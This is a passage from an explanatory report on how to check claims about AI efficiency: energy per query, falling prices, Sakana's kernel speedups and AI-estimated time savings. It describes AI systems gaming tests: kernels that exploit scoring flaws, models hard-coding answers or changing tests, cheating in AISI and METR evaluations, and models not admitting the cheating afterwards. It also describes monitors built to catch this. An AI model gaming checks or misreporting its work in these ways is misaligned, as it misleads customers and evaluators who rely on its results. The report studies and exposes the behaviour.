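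Google's claim of a 44-fold carbon reduction can be partly checked against its environmental reports, which show that market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 135 to 94 grams, a factor of 1.44. Combined with the 33-fold reduction in energy use, this gives a 47-fold reduction in electricity emissions. Hardware emissions fell less, which brings the total reduction to 44-fold. Location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so by that measure electricity emissions would have fallen 35-fold.

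### Other disclosures and outside estimates

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and about 0.32 mL of water. He did not say what the figures included or how they were calculated. CBS News set the energy figure beside Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini, which is about 30% lower. However, Altman's figure is an average and Google's is a median. When a few queries use far more energy than the rest, the average is higher than the median, so Gemini would look more efficient even if the two systems were identical.

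Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* covers more of the life cycle, including the manufacture of servers. For a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of one), it reports 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 mL of water. That is about 170 times Google's water figure, but the two figures count such different things that readers can't infer from the ratio which company cools its machines more efficiently. According to Willison, two environmental consultancies reviewed the study, so it had more outside scrutiny than Altman's sentence. Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on it, says hardware accounts for a significant share of the footprint but is hard to measure because manufacturers release so little data.

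Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical GPT-4o query uses about 0.3 Wh. Its researcher had to assume the model's size (about 100 billion parameters active at a time) and the chips it ran on. The estimate is close to Altman's, which makes his figure more believable, but we still can't tell from it what he counted.

More recent figures mostly repeat old ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* cites a 2026 Stanford review that puts a ChatGPT query at about 2 Wh. ETN's *Paljonko ChatGPT-kysely kuluttaa?* reports the same number from the company Surfshark, which averaged public estimates ranging from 0.3 to 3 Wh. Averaging estimates with different boundaries doesn't produce a better measurement. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, October 2026) still relies on the 2025 figures from Google, Altman and Epoch AI. At Surfshark's figure of 2.5 billion queries a day, using 2 Wh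 per query instead of 0.34 Wh raises the daily total from 0.85 to 5 gigawatt-hours.

Even outsiders who measure an open model's energy use on their own hardware can get different results. Elsworth and colleagues cite two such measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1, roughly 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. One likely reason is batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each uses less energy. Some tests run one request at a time, which makes results easy to compare but leaves idle capacity that a commercial service would use.

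### The price of a benchmark score

Prices are easier for outsiders to check, because developers publish what they charge per million tokens. The price of one query is

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{input tokens}}{10^6} \times \text{input rate} + \frac{\text{output tokens}}{10^6} \times \text{output rate}$$

Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking* lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 300-token question with a 2,000-token answer costs about 2.1 cents, nearly all of it for the answer. A model with lower rates can therefore cost more per question if its answers are longer.

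Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Epoch AI used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For each score, it found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, taking into account how many tokens the model used. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to $1/(1-0.47)^4 \approx 12.7$-fold a year. Epoch AI published its data and code, so a sceptic can change an assumption and recalculate the result. Nobody outside Google can do that with the 33-fold claim. Epoch AI also held the score fixed, whereas Google compared the median prompts of two months.

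The price drop in the summary's main example is much steeper than the average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the 75% is adjusted for guessing and means 81.25% of answers were correct. The example comes from the period just after a model first reaches a score, when prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year.

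Customers' costs will usually fall by less than the estimated 13-fold, because the estimate assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and developers may train models specifically for the tests. Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test score a model had to reach. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

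*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a far smaller fall of about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Much of the gap arises because Zhu estimated how the posted price per token changed across the whole market for models of equal ability, instead of following the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu did not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate.

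Estimates based on public prices still depend partly on developers' own testing. Zhu's scale of ability is based on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and developers supplied 40% of the scores on them. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the estimated fall in price by more than half under two of the three methods Zhu tried. The ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but calculating a price index also requires knowing how much better it is, and the data are less reliable on that.

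A model can cost more per task even when its developer lowers a token price. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut one of its token charges by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, yet the model cost $3.69 per benchmark task, compared with $3.14 for its predecessor. The newer model used more tokens to reason and answer.

### Price and cost

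The price a customer pays for an answer also differs from the developer's cost of producing it. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that costs it $2, and a year later charges $1 for a job that costs it 80 cents. The price has fallen 10-fold but the cost only 2.5-fold, because the developer's profit margin has shrunk. Epoch AI itself suggests that prices may fall so quickly at first because a developer can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Selling at a loss could also make prices fall faster than costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors' money allows AI companies to do this.

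Outsiders have tried to infer the margin. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) notes that a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan lets a subscriber use about $14,000 worth of tokens at list prices, and concludes that list prices must be almost entirely profit. That doesn't follow, because the plan could lose money on its heaviest users and recover it from the many who use far less. Large customers may also pay less than list prices, but their discounts are usually confidential.

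The price of a fixed score is also a poor guide to a developer's total spending. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, even as existing abilities became cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers can budget from the posted price and a token count, but investors need the developer's accounts to judge whether that price can last.

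## When a system exploits the test that scores it

A developer can also publish a wrong figure because its AI system got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The risk is greatest when a system tries thousands of solutions and keeps whichever scores best, because a false result can easily outscore every genuine one. Reward hacking led Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, to announce in February 2025 that its software could make common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster.

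### Sakana's hundredfold speedups

The software, called the AI CUDA Engineer, writes kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics chip. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices. A specialist can often write a faster kernel for a particular job, but specialists are rare. Clark pointed out in *Import AI 401* that automating their work would make it cheaper and quicker to train the next generation of models.

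Sakana tested its system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* explains that the test runs a new kernel on random inputs, compares its output with PyTorch's, and times both. PyTorch's time is the baseline for the speedup.

In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models first translated each PyTorch operation into a working kernel. In every later round they proposed four new versions, which the system checked for correctness and timed. The system then showed the models up to five correct versions, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for a better one.

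The median speedup was 1.34x across all 250 tasks, and 1.52x across the 186 on which the system matched or beat PyTorch. Sakana's announcement gave more prominence to speedups of 10x to 100x. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) listed a 57x gain for multiplying by a diagonal matrix (one with only zeros off the diagonal). Gains on complete neural networks were mostly much smaller, such as 1.24x and 1.4x for two image models, though one simple network reached 7x.

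Sakana also released more than 17,000 of its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Within days, they found that a kernel credited with a 150x speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana then admitted that a memory flaw in its scoring code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes an improved version of the benchmark, lists a hack of this type. The test reads the kernel's answer from memory that already holds PyTorch's correct one, so a kernel that does nothing appears correct and extremely fast.

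Sakana apologised, closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper. It had already caught the system reusing the output of a previous PyTorch run, and had thrown out some early results as a result.

### How a search finds the flaw

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose one candidate kernel in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the test and shows a 100x speedup, while the best valid kernel for each task reaches 1.5x. If the system tries 40 candidates per task, it will pick a kernel that exploits the flaw on about 4% of tasks, or ten out of 250. The average reported speedup then rises from 1.5x to 5.4x and the best result is 100x, but the median is still 1.5x.

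The result can be worse than this in a real search, because the search shows the models its fastest kernels as examples to improve on. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that in a similar system, once one attempt had used a hack, later attempts tended to reuse it.

Later evidence on Sakana's system fits this pattern, since the revised figures are close to the original median. In an interview relayed by Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha put the preliminary corrected gains nearer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1x to 2x. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025). The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded flawed tasks.

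The 2026 study re-examined Sakana's original kernels. For each of 59 tasks, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel's code and, if it rejected that kernel, moved on to the next fastest. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52, at most one per task, with an average speedup of 1.13x.

| Source | What the figure covers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's announcement, February 2025 | Selected best results | 10x to 100x |
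| Sakana's first report, February 2025 | Median of 250 tasks | 1.34x |
| Sakana's chief executive, after the correction | Preliminary range | 1.1x to 2x |
| Sakana's follow-up, September 2025 | Average of 200 tasks, new run | 3.13x |
| Sakana's follow-up, September 2025 | Same run without the flawed tasks | 1.49x |
| Review of the original kernels, March 2026 | Geometric mean of 52 accepted kernels | 1.13x |

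These figures cover different tasks and use different kinds of average, so they don't show a steady decline. The 1.13x figure also comes from researchers comparing Sakana's system with their own, and it relies on Sakana's timings. But a real gain between 1.1x and 2x looks likely. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reached 1.81x with a single model on the same kind of task in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025).

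### Correct answers, misleading speedups

Sakana's follow-up lists 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed. If the 3.13x and 1.49x figures are simple averages, those 88 tasks averaged a speedup of about 5.2x. Some of that speedup came from kernels that gave correct answers.

One example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which had also produced one of the original announcement's largest gains. The benchmark's PyTorch code did not take advantage of the matrix's zeros. Sakana's kernel multiplied each row by one number and ran 51 times faster. That gain is real, but the baseline was weak, and a competent programmer could have got much of the same gain by writing better PyTorch code.

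In another task, the last steps included a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one entry, so the result was always 1 whatever the earlier steps produced. A kernel that wrote 1 directly showed a 124x speedup. Its answer is correct, but the speedup is useless in practice because a sensible network wouldn't do a long calculation and then discard the result.

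Lange and colleagues built a more robust benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. Their system achieved speedups of up to 2.5x on it. For some simple operations, the speedup shrank on input sizes the system had not optimised for, so a customer with inputs of other sizes might gain less.

### Physical limits and other checks

Some false speed claims can be ruled out without seeing the code. A chip needs time to move data in and out of its memory, and manufacturers publish the maximum rate. Suppose a kernel must move 4 gigabytes on a chip that can move 2 terabytes a second:

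$$\frac{4 \text{ GB}}{2{,}000 \text{ GB/s}} = 0.002 \text{ s} = 2 \text{ ms}$$

A claimed time of 0.1 milliseconds (ms) is therefore impossible. It would require moving 40 terabytes a second, 20 times the chip's maximum.

Arithmetic takes time too, and a chip can calculate while it moves data, so the minimum time is the longer of the two:

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

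The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time Nvidia's H100 chip needs to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which need at least 0.138 ms at the chip's peak rate. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms. Any kernel that appears to finish in under 0.138 ms is not doing the full calculation at the stated precision.

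A physical limit catches only the most extreme fakes. If the limit is 2 ms and a kernel that does all the work takes 10 ms, a kernel that skips half the work and finishes in 5 ms passes the check with an apparent 2x speedup. The check can also raise false alarms, because chips do lower-precision arithmetic faster, so *Improving Efficiency* used a limit based on 16-bit arithmetic and flagged only kernels that beat it by more than 10%. Few did, and most of the hacks the researchers caught were slower than the limit.

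METR's quality filters had removed 43 of the original KernelBench tasks, for reasons such as outputs that hardly changed when the inputs did. For KernelBench v0.1, Stanford's team also repaired most of the flawed tasks and replaced the few it couldn't fix. It made many tasks larger because some had taken only a few microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. One simple operation now takes 6.97 ms instead of 0.013 ms. A new option draws test inputs from a wider range of distributions, which makes errors easier to catch.

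The team warns that new exploits keep appearing as it fixes the old ones and recommends that somebody read the code of any kernel with a very high score.

### What happens without the checks

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* shows how much a careful developer's figures can depend on such checks. The researchers combined the physical limit with an AI judge that read each kernel's code and a program that detected kernels built entirely from library functions. One setup using GPT-5.2 had an average speedup over PyTorch of 2.85x with these checks, but it would have been 5.34x without them.

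The checks also removed some kernels that worked. For one setup using the smaller GPT-5-mini, the average speedup rose from 1.27x to 2.28x when the researchers allowed kernels built only from library functions. A customer who just wants faster code might use those kernels, but the researchers excluded them to measure how well the models write new ones. A figure can therefore overstate a model's programming skill and still fairly reflect the time saved.

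The researchers also simply told GPT-5-mini not to cheat. In one setup, this cut the number of attempts that used only library functions from 345 to 51, but attempts that the judge labelled as gaming the test rose from 50 to 95. Gaming fell in two of the other three setups, but with results this mixed, a developer can't rely on the instruction to prevent it.

Another option is to keep part of the test hidden and treat a gain that appears only on the visible part as suspect. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of three leading models, compared the score agents were trying to improve with their results on tasks the researchers held back.

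Comparing scores across several benchmarks can also reveal an exploit. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the company's model raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. But its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, so the team investigated and found a reward hack. A less careful company could have published the score without knowing it was wrong.

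### How often models cheat

Evaluators often call this behaviour cheating, though they don't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. This is the right definition for an efficiency report, because a fake saving is worthless to the customer whether or not the model meant to deceive. NIST adds that cheating makes comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the intended rules can score lower than one that breaks them.

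NIST's late-2025 review collects findings from several groups. When the company Scale AI blocked models' access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

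That design works well for testing whether a model will cheat, but it gives little evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking on programming problems, found much higher rates on ambiguous problems, where the instructions did not determine the answer that the tests expected. On some of these, a model could hardly pass without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests. GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real software run faster, is closer to the work that a company would pay for. Its maintainers reported in 2025 that 30% of the worst model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

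In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports results from its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models search for a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system. An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged any action outside the task's rules. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. The monitor still misses some cases, so the reported cheating rates are minimums.

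All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike the study with impossible tasks, AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and it suggests that the details of a model's training matter more.

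These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14.1% of the published successes were fake. AISI's staff also read the records by hand, and as far as they know, no successful cheating affected the published results. AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators too little time for this review. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model's attempts to get around the rules set off a security alert at the institute but did no damage.

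Asking a model afterwards is not a reliable way to find out whether it cheated. The models' answers did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

### When cheating makes a result unusable

In June 2026, METR could not reliably estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

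| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

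Cost figures also depend on whether cheating counts as success. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks at $1 each, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. The cost per solved task is $2.00 if the cheats count as failures and $1.43 if they count as successes. An automatic scorer that doesn't detect the cheating will produce the lower figure, and the developer may not know that it's wrong.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The model had cheated on an independent test, which made METR more dependent on the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the published statement, though METR says the company's review didn't change its conclusions.

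### AlphaEvolve and results that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches much like Sakana's system. Language models propose programs, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It therefore has the same risk, but for some of its results, outsiders don't have to trust the scorer.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous best known arrangement had 592. Google published the coordinates, so anyone with an ordinary computer can quickly check that all 593 spheres touch the central one and that none of the $593 \times 592 / 2 = 175{,}528$ pairs overlap. If the search had exploited a flaw in Google's scoring code, this check would expose it.

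AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method uses when applied twice. Again, anyone can expand the formulas and confirm that they give the right product. This check shows that the method works, but not how much time it would save on a real chip, where additions and moving data also take time.

Google's claims about its own operations are different. It reported that a rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

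The last two numbers are at least consistent with each other. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel originally took about 5% of training time. That share is plausible for a common operation, but only Google knows the actual figure.

The 0.7% is harder to assess, because it compares Google's data centres with what would have happened under the old rule. Google has good reason to measure this accurately for its own use, since keeping a rule that wasted capacity would lose it money, but it has less reason to publish a disappointing result. Google has published the new rule and records of past workloads from some of its data centres, so outsiders could test the rule on those workloads. To estimate the saving across Google's data centres today, they would need current records that only Google has.

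## When an AI model estimates the time it has saved

Outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's spheres on an ordinary computer, but they can't check a time saving that way, because the hours a person would have spent without AI never happened and have to be estimated. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate those hours from 100,000 conversations with users. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup.

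### Where the 80% comes from

For each conversation, Anthropic's researchers prompted Claude to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same tasks, given the right skills, background information and tools. In a separate prompt, they asked it how many minutes the user had spent, judging by the number and complexity of the messages, realistic typing speeds, and the time needed to read and review Claude's replies. Both numbers in the ratio are therefore Claude's guesses about work it helped to do. The researchers then sorted the conversations using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and took the median estimates for each task.

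The estimated time saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images but about 95% for compiling information from reports. Some users developed school curricula in 11 minutes, which Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%.

Anthropic warns that these figures probably overstate the savings somewhat, because they leave out the time people spend outside the chat checking and refining Claude's work. If the curriculum needed another hour of checking and editing, the saving would fall to 74% and the speedup to 3.8x. Anthropic did instruct Claude to allow for some work outside the conversation, such as running code, but Claude has no record of that work, so its allowance is a guess. Anthropic also notes that randomised controlled trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and some negative results, though some of them tested older models.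 In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it has started to survey users and link their answers to their usage.

Comparing the user with a professional can also understate the time saved, because an amateur who would have needed a whole day saves more than a professional who would have needed an hour. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, applied a lightly modified version of the method to about a million conversations from one week of November 2025. Only 46% of the conversations were for work, and Claude judged that in 12% of them the user could not have done the task alone. Those users have no obvious baseline, since they might have hired someone or given up.

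The larger sample gave averages of 3.1 hours without Claude and 15.4 minutes with it. The ratio is a 12x speedup, more than double the 5x in the first study. Some of the difference may come from using averages, because the first study took a median for each task, which limits the influence of very long estimates. A reader comparing the two speedups could easily mistake a change of method for an improvement in Claude.

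Claude also judged whether it had succeeded at each task, and gave itself a success rate of 67%. Suppose, as in the GDPval calculation, that the user has to redo the other 33% from scratch. The average time then rises to

$$15.4 + 0.33 \times 186 \approx 77 \text{ minutes},$$

and the speedup falls from 12x to 2.4x. This is too pessimistic if failed attempts are partly useful, but too optimistic if Claude grades itself generously. Appel and colleagues describe their measures as "directionally accurate" and caution that none of them is exact.

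### What the two validations tested

Anthropic validated Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI in two ways. First, it reworded the prompt, for example replacing "employee with appropriate skills" with "skilled professional", and ran each version on 1,800 conversations. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates from different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent across wordings, but they could still all be too high or too low.

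The second validation compared Claude's estimates with real working times. Anthropic took 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated how long each task would take and then recorded the actual time. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
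|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the tasks from shortest to longest. Claude did almost as well as the developers on this measure, which is impressive given how little information it had. Anthropic called Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers'. The gap is wider on the logarithmic measure. Squaring those correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in (logarithmic) working time, and Claude's for about 21%.

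Neither validation tested Claude's estimate of how long users spend with AI, the other term in the ratio. The real working times came only from software work, so they are weak evidence about legal work or lesson planning.

### How an inflated baseline inflates the saving

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the 80% figure is right. If Claude doubled its estimate for every task, the order of the tasks and both correlations in the table would stay the same, but the reported saving would change a lot.

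Suppose a task really takes $T$ minutes without AI, AI removes a share $s$ of that time, and the model estimates the baseline as $bT$ instead of $T$. Then

$$\text{reported saving} = 1 - \frac{(1-s)\,T}{bT} = 1 - \frac{1-s}{b}.$$

If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, the true saving is 50%. A model that estimates the baseline at 120 minutes inflates it by a factor of $b = 2$, so it reports a saving of $1 - 0.5/2 = 75\%$ and a speedup of 4x instead of 2x. With the same inflation, the model would report a 50% saving for an AI tool that saved no time.

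Solving the formula for $s$ shows which true savings could lie behind a reported 80%.

| Inflation of the baseline ($b$) | True saving | True speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 80% | 5x |
| 1.5 | 70% | 3.3x |
| 2 | 60% | 2.5x |
| 3 | 40% | 1.7x |
| 5 | 0% | 1x |

Underestimating the time users spend with AI also inflates the reported saving. If users spend twice as long as Claude estimates, and the baseline estimate is double the true time, a reported 80% saving is really 20%.

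We don't know $b$ for ordinary Claude conversations. On the software tasks, Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, so $b$ depends on job length. Overestimates were more common overall, and Anthropic concludes that real tasks may be slightly shorter than its figures suggest. If that holds beyond software tasks, the true saving is a little below 80%, even before counting time spent checking. Anthropic also used the 80% to project faster productivity growth for the US economy, so any error in the baseline carries over into that projection.

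Other tests give some reason to distrust models' time estimates. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks. The models overestimated by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. An error in this direction would make AI look slower than it is. However, Anthropic asked Claude to estimate the user's time rather than its own running time, so the result doesn't apply directly.

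*AgentTime* (2026) asked two newer models to estimate how long tasks would take a skilled professional and how long they would take the model itself. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about three times as long. These ratios imply speedups of about 4x and 3x before either model has done any work. In an extreme case, Fable 5 predicted 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours) for a person and 480 for itself, which implies a 500x speedup. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 250,000 and 240 minutes, which implies a speedup of over 1,000x. The two models nearly agree on how long the person would take, but they may have learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

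### Correcting the estimates with real times

A developer can correct an inflated baseline if it has enough real working times to compare with the model's estimates. *Think Fast* (2026), which relates what models can do to how long the same problems take people, shows one way to do this. The researchers recruited 17 experts, who made 733 attempts at problems from 12 benchmarks. They then showed Claude Opus 4.7 up to 50 problems from the same field with their solution times and asked it to estimate the rest. Finally, they used 1,075 pairs of real and estimated times, including some from existing data, to fit the relationship

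$$\log t_{\text{real}} = \alpha + \beta \log t_{\text{est}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

If a model's estimates are always double the true time, $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is $-\log 2$, which removes the doubling. Estimates that are too long for short tasks and too short for long ones raise $\beta$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the error that remains in individual estimates, and the researchers carried this uncertainty through to their results.

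They also measured how far the estimates were from the real times on average, as a ratio, so an estimate of 120 minutes for a 60-minute task is wrong by a factor of two. Readers of an efficiency report need this measure. In Anthropic's own experiment, adding ten timed examples raised one correlation slightly and lowered the other, but these changes don't show whether the baseline became less inflated.

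The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the timed tasks match those in the report. Benchmark problems have clear instructions and definite answers, so to correct a figure for office work, a company would have to time some of its own staff doing that work without AI.

### METR's trial on its own staff

In February 2026, METR published a trial of a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven of METR's technical staff had produced the transcripts in January. The study estimated speedups of about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks the staff used the agent for.

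METR improved on Anthropic's method by using transcript timestamps to measure the time people spent working with AI. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if they were running several agents. This method can overstate the time, because a single short message counts as ten minutes, or understate it, because half an hour of reading code without typing isn't counted.

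METR used two OpenAI models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR told GPT-5 to give no credit for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

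METR checked this AI judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the finished code and task descriptions alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a logarithmic correlation of 0.83. METR notes that this is higher than the 0.46 to 0.48 Anthropic reported for Claude, but the comparison is misleading because Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded working times, while METR compared its judge's estimates with other estimates. If people and the judge both tend to overestimate, the correlation won't show it.

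In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one. METR also asked several staff members, over a few days, how many times faster Claude Code had made their work. Every answer was below the speedup calculated from the judge's estimates, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Both comparisons suggest that the judge overestimates the baseline, though the staff answers aren't proof, because people can misjudge their own speed.

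The person with the highest estimated speedup, 11.6x, used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours on each of 26 days. Multiplying the speedup by the hours gives about 131 hours of engineering a day and 3,400 hours over the month, nearly two years of full-time work. This person often had more than ten terminal sessions open, so a very large output is possible, but it's harder to believe that METR would have assigned an engineer to that work for two years.

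### Why METR calls its result a soft upper bound

METR considers each person's speedup a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made them. It expects the true gain to be substantially lower, mainly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member looked at eight finished pieces of code and found that they would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for roughly 47% of the estimated time. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks" when it takes a long time but has little value.

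Its largest speedup, 196x, may be an example. A user had an agent evaluate 23 software tools with two messages, a job the judge estimated at 785 minutes. Without AI, an engineer might have tried three of them and picked the best. The other 20 evaluations may still be useful, but counting them as 11 hours saved exaggerates the benefit.

Several things can also make the judge's estimates too high. The staff specialise in their work and are probably faster at it than the generic "experienced software engineer" in the prompt. If a user closes a failed session without complaining, the judge tends to treat it as a success. Because it assesses each transcript separately, it can count the same job twice when the user starts again in a new session.

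Another reason is that people choose AI for the jobs where they expect it to help. METR (2026) discussed this problem again in May, in a note on Anthropic's 80% figure. An O*NET task is a group of many specific jobs, and people may use Claude for the ones where it saves the most time. Suppose "preparing reports" takes ten hours a week, and Claude speeds up only two of those hours, by 5x. The two hours become 24 minutes and the total falls to 8.4 hours, a speedup of 1.19x. Applying the 5x to the whole group would wrongly cut the ten hours to two.

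The upper bound is "soft" because someone could gain more from AI outside Claude Code, for example when writing in a chat window. METR thinks this is unlikely for the staff in its trial.

### Half the hours at 4x

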